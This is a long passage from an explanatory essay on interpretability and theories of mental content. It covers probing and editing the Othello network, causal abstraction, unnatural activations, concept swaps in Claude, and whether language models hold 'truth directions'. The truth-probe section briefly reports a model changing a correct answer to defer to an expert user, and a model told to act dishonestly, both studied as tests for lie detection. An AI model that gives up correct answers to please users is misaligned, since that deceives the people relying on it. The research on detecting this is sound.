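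To find out whether the network used this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited its activations. They calculated which small changes would make the probe more likely to classify a particular square as black instead of white, and repeated such changes until the classification flipped. Later layers also used unedited activations from earlier in the computation, which partly undid the edit, so the researchers repeated it at each subsequent layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal if that square were black, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

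Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, the edited boards were ones that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have seen them in training. On these boards, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

These results are persuasive partly because the experimenters trained the probe only on discs and chose the edit only to change the probe's output. Apart from a little tuning of where the edits began, nothing in the procedure pushed the network towards moves that fit the edited board. If the network didn't use the information the probe decoded, there would be no reason to expect its predicted moves to fit that board.

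Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), so the label for each colour switches as the players alternate. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6% accurate, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75%.

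The linear probes for colour had failed for the same reason that a weighted sum of two light sensors' readings cannot detect an edge. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Its colour depends on whether two facts agree, which a weighted sum of the two cannot compute.

Editing became much simpler with the right description. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors. Without an edit, the average was about 2.7 in both cases.

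However, the network can apparently also find legal moves without its complete representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, the network may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses an internal state without showing that the network always depends on that state.

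In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. This extends the decoding evidence from one small network to more kinds of network, but they did not repeat the causal test.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Editing a square tests one feature at a time. To test whether a network works through a particular series of steps, researchers can use causal abstraction, which compares interventions on the network with the same interventions on a written algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the method with a task that psychologists give to children and animals.

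The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the same relation holds in both. For two circles and two stars, the answer is yes, because both pairs match. For a circle with a square and a star with a moon, it is also yes, because both pairs differ. For two circles and a star with a moon, it is no. One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

- *B*₁ = 1 if the first two objects match, and 0 otherwise
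- *B*₂ = 1 if the last two objects match, and 0 otherwise
- The answer is yes if *B*₁ = *B*₂, and no otherwise

Here is a network for the task, adapted from theirs. Each object is coded as 0 or 1, giving four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄. The first layer has four units:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

Let *a* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* = *h*₃ + *h*₄. Each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it differs. The later layers compute

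*y* = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)),

and the network's answer is yes when *y* = 0.

| First pair | Second pair | *a* | *b* | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Differ | Match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Match | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |

The network always gives the right answer, but so would many networks that never compare the first pair by itself. To claim that this one follows the algorithm, we need a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. We propose that *B*₁ is 1 when *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and likewise for *B*₂ with *h*₃ and *h*₄.

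We can test the map with a swap. We run the network on an input where both pairs match, such as (0, 0, 1, 1), and then on one where the first pair differs, such as (0, 1, 1, 1). We copy *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, the corresponding change sets *B*₁ to 0 and leaves *B*₂ at 1, so the predicted answer is no. In the network, *a* becomes 1 and *b* stays at 0, which makes *y* 0.01, so the answer is no, as predicted.

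There are 16 possible inputs, so we can make 256 such swaps. The algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer in all of them. Researchers call the share of correct predictions the interchange intervention accuracy, or here the swap accuracy. Suppose we had wrongly mapped *B*₁ to *h*₁ alone. Copying only *h*₁ often fails to carry over whether the pair matched, so the algorithm predicts only 176 of the 256 answers (69%). The network's answers without swaps are the same under both maps, so only the swaps reveal the mistake.

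Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and other researchers trained a network on a version of this task, they could not find groups of units that corresponded to the algorithm's variables. They succeeded after rotating the activations. A rotation describes the same activations along new axes, each a mix of many units, just as turning the grid on a map leaves the towns where they are. The experimenter swaps the values along some of the new axes and then rotates the result back.

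A computer finds the rotation by trying many swaps and adjusting the axes until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The experimenter then measures the swap accuracy on new swaps. In the Othello experiments, the probe was trained on the board state, and the network's moves provided a separate check. Here the search chooses the map by how often it produces the predicted output, so a flexible enough map might produce that output even if the network doesn't follow the algorithm.

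### Can any network match any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then a perfect match always exists, whatever the algorithm's intermediate steps. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
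4. The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for large networks in practice. The result follows, roughly, because every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can assign to each pattern the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. A swap gives the variables a new combination of values. The reverse of the map then turns this combination into activations, and it can produce a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to convert the resulting pattern into an output.

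The proof does not guarantee that anyone can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. For the task with two pairs of objects, a powerful non-linear map had a swap accuracy of over 80% on a small network with random weights. On the trained network, linear maps matched the algorithm much better in the early layers than in the third, which suggested where the comparisons were. This difference disappeared with the non-linear map. But for another algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, even the non-linear map did no better than about 50%.

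Sutter and colleagues got a more extreme result on the task with Juana and Kristi, using Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and from many stages of training. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With a non-linear map, the swap accuracy was 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence that a trained network follows the algorithm.

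The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects in 1988. Suppose a simple automaton alternates between two states, red and green. A rock changes slightly from moment to moment, passing through physical states *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄. If we define "red" as *p*₁ or *p*₃, and "green" as *p*₂ or *p*₄, the rock goes through red, green, red and green. We could match the rock to any other sequence in the same way, so on a sufficiently loose definition of "implements", a rock implements every automaton.

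David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and have the right causal relations. It would also have to behave correctly in situations that never arise. Our labels for the rock do not meet this condition, because they imply nothing about what the rock would have done in a different state.

As Geiger and colleagues point out, this reply does not refute the result by Sutter and colleagues. Their maps do predict what would happen if someone changed an intermediate state. But their theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim, because it applies only to a network that already solves the task. It does not imply that a rock is a computer, though it does cast doubt on claims about how the network reaches its answers.

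### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, and there is some evidence that this restriction is useful. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a powerful non-linear map had almost perfect swap accuracy at every stage of training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance on the task, and approached perfect only in the fully trained model. The linear map's accuracy therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

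Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify the restriction in general. A linear map's swap accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may supply part of the solution. Allowing only linear maps could also exclude genuine codes. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store each symbol's position in the size of its vector, and a linear map does not separate that position from the symbol's identity. Research on the Othello network also shows that we can easily miss a linear code if we describe the feature in the wrong terms.

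Geiger and colleagues prefer a different response. They accept that if some map matches an algorithm to a network, the network implements it, but only in a minimal sense that need not explain anything. They illustrate the problem with a circuit that has two intermediate units. One records whether the first pair matches, but no other unit uses that record. The other computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A sufficiently complicated map can still match this circuit to the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, but only if we count rewiring the second unit as an intervention on the first comparison. Most people would deny that the circuit really follows the algorithm.

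They argue that a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child compares shapes and facial expressions by first judging each pair, she should manage the same task with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. A map fitted to some inputs should also give the right swap results for inputs of a different kind. The non-linear maps for the Pythia models failed this test. Swap accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another.

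This response is more convincing because it gives a reason to reject a map without assuming a linear code. The boundary isn't sharp, since someone has to decide how different the new inputs must be. The Pythia maps succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, so an experimenter who tested only those would have been misled. It therefore makes sense to also run the same search on an untrained network, as researchers do with probes.

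### Unnatural activations

Even with a restricted map, an intervention can put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the hand-built network, at least one of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is 0 for any input, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ cannot both be positive. But if we copy only *h*₁ from an input that begins with 1, 0 into a run on one that begins with 0, 1, both units have the value 1. This happened in 16 of the 256 swaps with the wrong map. In all 16, the algorithm predicted the network's answer correctly, so these swaps counted in favour of a false hypothesis.

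Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that swapping values between activations can hardly avoid producing states outside a network's natural range. Suppose a network has two units and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Enough swaps will produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, because only then can every combination of naturally occurring values also occur naturally.

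They also measured the effect in three common methods, including the search for a rotation, and found each time that the altered activations were farther from natural ones than different samples of natural activations were from each other. Steering can change activations even more, since some experiments multiply a feature's natural value by as much as 15.

An unnatural activation does no harm if the later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. But the intervention may activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose we add a unit to our network that computes max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.5). No input ever activates it, because *h*₁ + *h*₂ is never more than 1, but the unnatural swap does. If that unit helped to produce the predicted answer, we would wrongly conclude that we had found the network's usual method. The unit might also change behaviour that the experimenter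 was not measuring.

Grant and colleagues do not claim that published results are wrong. As a partial remedy, they change the search to penalize interventions that move activations far from natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without changing swap accuracy.

How much an unused pathway should worry us depends on what the experiment measures. Such a pathway could easily give the predicted answer in a yes-or-no task, but it is much less likely to give almost exactly the right set of legal moves on a thousand edited Othello boards. The same reasoning supports the experiments on MT, where the current was unnatural but pushed choices in the predicted direction at nearly every site where it had an effect.

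### Swapping concepts in a large language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a more ambitious set of tests. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so, and then tested whether the model also uses these states for silent reasoning.

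They begin with the effect of a small change. If we nudge the activations *h* in one layer, the activations in the final layer change too, both at the current word and at later ones. For small nudges, this relationship is approximately linear, so we can describe it with a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this matrix for many positions in a thousand texts and took the average, *J*. A further matrix, *W*, which is part of the model, converts final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Leaving out some rescaling, the scores for an intermediate layer are

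*W* *J* *h*.

Each row of *WJ* is a direction associated with one word. If *h* lies far along the direction for "Spanish", the model is in a state that, averaged over many contexts, makes it more likely to output "Spanish" now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to output a word from the effects of a particular sentence. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any point, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations.

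This method avoids part of the objection by Sutter and colleagues. The map is linear, and the model's weights and a general collection of texts determine the directions in advance, so the map is not fitted to make a particular swap succeed.

The most informative test is a swap. The experimenters measure how far the activations lie along two word directions, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else as it was. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe what happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the experimenters exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

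| Task | Without the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

The first result is weak evidence by itself. The experimenters chose the direction because it makes the model more likely to say "French", so the method nearly guarantees that answer. The answers about greetings and currency are stronger evidence, because the model has to combine the altered state with other knowledge. The continuation also did not drift into French, which we would expect it to do if the swap had simply made all words connected with France more likely.

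The continuation stayed in Spanish after the swap, so the model must have some other way of keeping to the language, either a separate state that carries the same information or a process that copies the style of the preceding text. The swapped state is therefore not the model's only record of the language, but it seems to be the one the model uses to answer questions about the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the strongest word directions. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did much worse on tasks that require several steps of silent reasoning. This supports the claim that such reasoning depends on these directions. Ablation is less specific than the swap because removing many directions at once does not show which information each task needed. It may also leave the activations in an unnatural state.

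Other findings in the paper rest on decoding. When the experimenters told the model to calculate 3² − 2 in its head while writing an unrelated sentence, the scores for an intermediate layer picked out 9 and then 7. The numbers appeared in the right order and the sentence did not mention them, so they are good evidence that the model was doing the calculation. But without an intervention, they don't show that the model used the 9 to get the 7.

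Anthropic was studying its own model, which makes independent checks important. Neel Nanda, who helped find the linear code in the Othello network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on a model with publicly available weights. He reports the replication in his commentary, which Anthropic published together with the one by Dehaene and Naccache.

The method can find only what a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary can express, and Gurnee and colleagues consider the picture it gives approximate and incomplete. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a model may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. A researcher could locate an internal state that encodes such a distinction, change it and reliably predict the effect on the output, and still be unable to say what the state was about.

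## How is it settled what a state represents?

An experimenter can show that an internal state carries information and that the system uses it, but several accounts of what the state represents may still fit everything she has observed. To choose between them, she needs a theory of content, which explains what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Such theories usually appeal to what the state is for.

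### The toad and the cardboard strip

A toad snaps at things that move like a worm. According to Neander's *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, the object has to be of a suitable size, longer than it is wide, and moving in the direction of its length. Crickets and millipedes qualify. So does a strip of cardboard that an experimenter pulls lengthwise past the toad, but not a stunned worm that the experimenter strings up and moves sideways. When a suitable object passes, certain cells in the toad's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, fire rapidly.

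This rapid firing carries information about food, because most things that move like this near a toad are edible. If an experimenter stimulated the cells and the toad snapped at empty air, we would also have good evidence that the toad uses the information. But the firing might represent food, prey (an animal of a kind that toads eat) or just something worm-shaped and moving. The table shows whether rapid firing would be accurate under each description. A stunned cricket moved sideways would not normally make the cells fire rapidly, but Neander notes that it can if the toad has neurological damage.

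| What sets off the firing | "Food" | "Prey" | "Worm-shaped mover" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cricket walking past | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A strip of meat pulled lengthwise | Accurate | Error | Accurate |
| A strip of cardboard pulled lengthwise | Error | Error | Accurate |
| A stunned cricket moved sideways | Accurate | Accurate | Error |

More recordings would not settle whether a toad that snaps at cardboard has made a mistake, because people can disagree about that even when they agree on exactly when the cells fire and what the toad does next.

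*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises the same question about artificial networks. If a direction in a network's activations responds to pictures of cats, what makes it represent cats rather than cat-shaped things? The paper also points out that researchers use "feature" both for the direction and for what it represents. This makes the question easy to overlook, because calling the direction "the cat feature" seems to answer it.

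### Three problems of determinacy

The toad illustrates the problem of choosing a description. *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality* (Morgan and Piccinini, 2017) discusses a simpler case, marine bacteria with tiny magnetic crystals that guide them towards oxygen-free water, where they do best. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the crystals represent north or oxygen-free water. Suppose somebody moves the bacteria from the northern hemisphere to the southern, where swimming north along the Earth's magnetic field takes them up towards the surface. The crystals still indicate north correctly, so they are in error only if they represent oxygen-free water.

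A different problem is how far along the causal chain the content lies. When someone sees a cow, the cow's hide reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off activity in the brain. We would like to say that this activity represents the cow, but it also depends on the hide, the light and the image. Measuring information gives the wrong answer here. If a brain state *r* depends on the cow *c* only by way of the retinal image *i*, then

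*I*(*c*; *r*) ≤ *I*(*i*; *r*),

so the state carries at least as much information about the image as about the cow. If every state represented whatever it carried most information about, our perceptions would be about our own retinas, and the toad would be right about the cardboard.

W. V. Quine raised a further problem, originally about translation. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A neuron that fires for rabbits raises the same difficulty. An experimenter can separate ripeness from redness by using apples that are green when ripe, but she cannot show an animal a rabbit without showing it rabbit parts.

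The linguist can point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. If the speaker agrees, this rules out "rabbit part" as a translation only if the linguist has translated "the same" correctly, when it might mean "part of the same animal as". Anderson's argument about mental images similarly changed one part of a theory and adjusted another so that every prediction stayed the same. Quine concluded that no fact decides between the translations, while some dualists take such indeterminacy as evidence that the mind is immaterial.

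### Content from biological function

Naturalists often try to solve these problems with biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. A heart can fail to pump, and a state whose function is to indicate food can likewise occur when there is no food. That would be an error, so a theory based on function allows for misrepresentation, unlike a purely informational one. But it still doesn't settle what the toad's cells represent. Toads benefited from detecting worm-like movers because those movers were food, so the cells' function could be to indicate either worm-like movers or food.

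Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both base content on function. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that Millikan emphasises whatever consumes the state, while Neander emphasises whatever produces it. The toad's consumer is the machinery for snapping and swallowing, which helped the toad's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. This suggests that the state represents food and misrepresents the cardboard. The producer is the visual system, which responds to the cardboard as it does to anything worm-like that moves. Nothing has gone wrong in the toad, and theorists who emphasise the producer usually deny that an unfavourable environment is enough for misrepresentation.

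On either approach, the tester has to know the system's history. Two toads could behave identically in every experiment, yet their states could represent different things if natural selection had favoured their ancestors for different reasons. For an artificial network, training takes the place of natural selection, and researchers can often document it in full.

A tester who follows Millikan also has to identify the consumer. This is easy in a toad that snaps, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea doubts that there is a principled way to do it inside a brain, as Salay (2021) explains in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*. The experiments on motion perception give his doubt some support. Monkeys judged motion almost as well when Katz and colleagues had silenced LIP, the area that had seemed to add up the evidence from MT.

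Functional role semantics also appeals to what later processes do with a state, but not to evolution. On this theory, a state's content depends on how it interacts with the system's other states, much as the meaning of "bachelor" depends on its connection with "unmarried". Harding cites several researchers who think the theory suits language models. To apply it, a tester would have to know a great many of the model's internal relations. Even then, she might learn that the states for Paris and France are related in the same way as those for Rome and Italy, but not what makes any of them refer to a place. Morgan and Piccinini consider this the main weakness of the theory in its pure form, because the content of many states seems to depend on their relation to the world.

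### Content from structure

A map represents a city partly because relations on the map match relations in the city. If *f* assigns a place in the city to each point on the map, then *f*(*a*) is between *f*(*b*) and *f*(*c*) whenever *a* is between *b* and *c*. Mathematicians call a match that preserves relations a homomorphism. Such matches are common, and the cracks in a ceiling might happen to match the New York subway without representing it. The psychologist Randy Gallistel therefore adds two conditions, which Morgan and Piccinini set out. Information from the thing represented must produce the match, and the system must be able to deal successfully with that thing by manipulating the structure that matches it.

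They argue that leading models of place cells meet these conditions. In these models, a patch of activity moves through a network of cells as the animal moves. The arrangement of the whole network matches the layout of the surroundings, and a single cell contributes to the map but is not a representation by itself.

Shea's theory similarly requires that a structural match, or a simpler correlation, help explain how the system performs its task. According to Salay, the system must pursue this task persistently, in various ways and despite obstacles. A rat that takes a short route to a place, or a detour when that route is blocked, has such a task, but a thermostat does not, because it has no other way to proceed if a part breaks. Natural selection or learning must also have stabilised the behaviour.

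To apply this theory, the tester has to know what the task is and which match or correlation explains success at it. If the toad's task is getting food, the correlation between the firing and food explains why snapping helps, which favours the description "food". A structural match would not settle what is represented without the task. A map that fits the floor of a maze fits the ceiling equally well, and we take it to represent the floor because the rat runs there.

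It is less clear how any of these theories solves Quine's problem, since an animal that catches a rabbit also catches its undetached parts. A naturalist can reply that "rabbit" gives a simpler explanation of the animal's success, but she is then relying on simplicity, not experiment. Neander acknowledges that naturalists themselves still disagree about the solutions they have offered.

### When is a response to a car an error?

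The fusiform face area responds most strongly to faces, but it also responds to some objects that resemble them, such as the front of a car with two round headlights. This response is an error if the area's task is to detect people, but correct if its task is to detect anything arranged like a face for other areas to process further.

An experimenter could use the definitions that Pohl and colleagues propose to measure how sensitive the area is to real faces and to face-like patterns, but she could not determine from those measurements which of the two the area is supposed to detect. Frequent responses to cars would not rule out finding people as its task. Suppose that missing a person is ten times as bad as taking a second look at a car. The area should then respond whenever the chance of a real face is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so an area that did its job perfectly would respond to many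 things that are not faces.

The neuroscientists in Favela and Machery's survey who refused to say that the brain area had misrepresented a house may have been unsure what the area's task was.

### Harding's test for misrepresentation

Harding proposes a way to test for error in a language model. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun, if it meets three criteria:

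- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

To test whether a model's activations carry information about a property, an experimenter trains a probe to predict the property from them. To test whether the model uses that information, the experimenter changes the activations so that probes predict the property with less confidence, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might give "is" a 99% chance and "are" a 1% chance after "the man with the children". If removing the information about singular and plural makes the chances equal, the model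 was probably using it. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else.

The test for misrepresentation goes further than most experiments on networks. Harding's example is BERT, a language model from 2018, after additional training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose that BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. She can test this in four steps:

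1. She trains several probes to predict each word's part of speech from a layer's activations. She trains others on properties that should stay the same, such as the part of speech of "danced".
2. She checks the predictions for "waltzes". Suppose the probes give "verb" a 90% chance.
3. She changes the activations until the probes favour "noun", while keeping the predictions of the other probes nearly the same.
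4. She lets the later layers run, and sees whether BERT now considers the sentence more likely to be grammatical.

If it does, a mistake about "waltzes" in that layer helps explain the mistaken judgement. The researcher does not know how the later layers read the activations, so she needs several probes and treats each as a guess at how they might.

Copying in activations from a sentence that BERT judges correctly would be simpler, and researchers do this when they compare a network with an algorithm. Harding objects that this assumes the state for the other sentence was accurate. Copying can show at most that the output would have improved if the state had matched the one for that sentence, not that it would have improved if the state had been correct.

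The procedure makes claims of error testable, but only after the researcher has chosen a task and a property. If an experimenter quieted the toad's tectal cells as the cardboard went past, the toad would do better if the task were eating, because it would no longer snap at cardboard, but worse if the task were snapping at worm-shaped moving objects. The procedure also requires the experimenter to correct the toad's state about food without changing its state about worm-like movement, which may be impossible if the same firing carries both. Harding accepts that when two properties cannot be separated, it may be truly indeterminate which one the system represents, and says that the three criteria do not by themselves determine what a state represents.

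### Do language models represent truth?

Researchers have tried to find internal states of language models that indicate whether a statement is true, partly to build a lie detector. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data to check that it had learned more than the topics.

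Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong wherever it had been right before. Adding the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

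*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned this conclusion, suggesting that the result depended more on the language model than on the probe. It tested models from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. It counted a probe as successful if it did better than chance on negated statements, which is a lenient criterion.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the result also depends on the layer. They trained linear probes at every layer of four models on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on negated ones. Their score is 1 if the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 if it does no better than chance, and 0 if it ranks every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10 of their main model, a version of Llama with 32 layers, the score on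 negated statements was close to 0, but in the middle layers the probes handled negation well.

A score of 0 is more informative than a score of 0.5 because it means the probe was responding to something systematic. The table shows what that could have been.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
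| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

The truth of a statement always agrees with whether its city and country belong together if the statement is affirmative, and always disagrees if it is negated. A state that indicates whether the city and country belong together would therefore look like a perfect representation of truth until someone tested it on negated statements. This does not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, though, because they probed the last few layers of a 60-layer model and not the early ones.

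Probes on later layers have limits too. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average on simple statements about cities, which suggests it had found something more general than arithmetic. But a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations carried information about the answer, apparently in a different direction. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers or intervene on the activations. Their models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

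Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They did little better than chance, scoring about 0.55, on two further sets of answers:

- In one set, the model answered a science or maths question and then changed its answer when a user with relevant expertise preferred another. Ying and colleagues counted the new answer as a lie.
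- In the other, the model had been told to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements as lies because these went against what the user expected.

These scores are hard to interpret without assuming what the probes ought to detect. A user's doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that their answer to a mathematical question is correct, so the model may sometimes have come to treat that answer as true. In the set about pretending, a probe would have scored 0 if it perfectly tracked literal truth and 1 if it perfectly tracked honesty as the experimenters defined it, but the probes apparently tracked neither perfectly.

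A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as specific ones. But a weighted sum can also combine several narrow signals, so this success is weaker evidence for a single signal that means "true". The interventions also cast doubt on a single signal. Pushing the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while using the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction seems the best candidate for representing truth as such, yet it has the weakest evidence of use. The model may still use it, because adding too much of a direction can disrupt a model that normally relies on it.

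Part of the difficulty may be that a probe with only two categories, true and false, has to classify every statement, including those about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two categories.

Suppose, finally, that a researcher found a state that passed every test on negation, counting and lying. It might still represent "people commonly say this" and not "this is true". If the state were active for a common misconception, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", it would be wrong as a representation of truth but right as a representation of what people say. In Harding's test, the researcher would switch the state off and see whether the model does better. The model would then do better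 at telling the truth, and perhaps worse at predicting what people write. Training encourages both, since the model first learns to predict text and then, in most chatbots, to give answers that people approve of. Harding points out that these stages have different objectives. A theory that bases content on training therefore needs a further reason to treat one objective as the model's task.

### States without a human label

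A probe can test only for properties that a researcher has already thought of, because someone has to label the examples. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this leaves a large part of a model's internal organisation unexamined.

Pierucci and colleagues use a mathematical argument to support their view that some of it may have no adequate human description. Every finite description could be listed in order of length, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, there are more ways to divide the possible states into two groups than there are descriptions, so most of these divisions have no description in any language. The argument relies on an idealised network, since a real computer stores each number with limited precision and so has only finitely many states. It also does not show that a trained model uses any of the indescribable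 divisions, which Pierucci and colleagues accept is an empirical question.

A missing word does not show that people lack the concept. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can easily understand the difference. A better test might be to translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences and then reconstruct the activations from the sentences alone. Existing systems do this, and the quality of the reconstruction indicates how much information survived the translation. However, information could be lost because the description was poor, even if a better one was possible.

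The toad may be a mild example of the same difficulty. "Food", "prey" and "worm-shaped mover" are our categories, and the toad's state might not match any of them exactly. If nobody could describe a state at all, a researcher might still find evidence that the system uses it, but she could not run Harding's test for misrepresentation, because correcting a state requires knowing the right label for the input.

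## Are representations observed or inferred?

Much of the debate about representations has taken for granted that experimenters can observe neural activity but have to infer that it represents something. Thomson and Piccinini reject this assumption and argue that neuroscientists now observe and manipulate representations as routinely as action potentials, the electrical pulses that neurons send.

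Thomson and Piccinini compare the question with an older one, whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or belong to separate cells. Staining and electron microscopy settled that dispute in favour of separate cells, and nobody had to accept either side's theory to trust the microscope. If Thomson and Piccinini are right, recording and stimulation have settled the existence of representations in the same way.

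### A memory that lasts through a delay

On their definition, a state *S* of a system represents that *P* if one of the system's functions is to produce *S* so that *S* carries information that *P* and can guide behaviour with respect to *P*. A motor command *S* represents that *P* if one of the system's functions is to produce *S* so that *S* brings *P* about. A command to pick up an orange therefore fails if the orange stays on the table.

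To find out whether a signal is a sensory representation, Thomson and Piccinini ask the experimenter to establish three things:

1. The signal carries information about something outside the system.
2. A range of similar signals corresponds systematically to a range of similar external states.
3. The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

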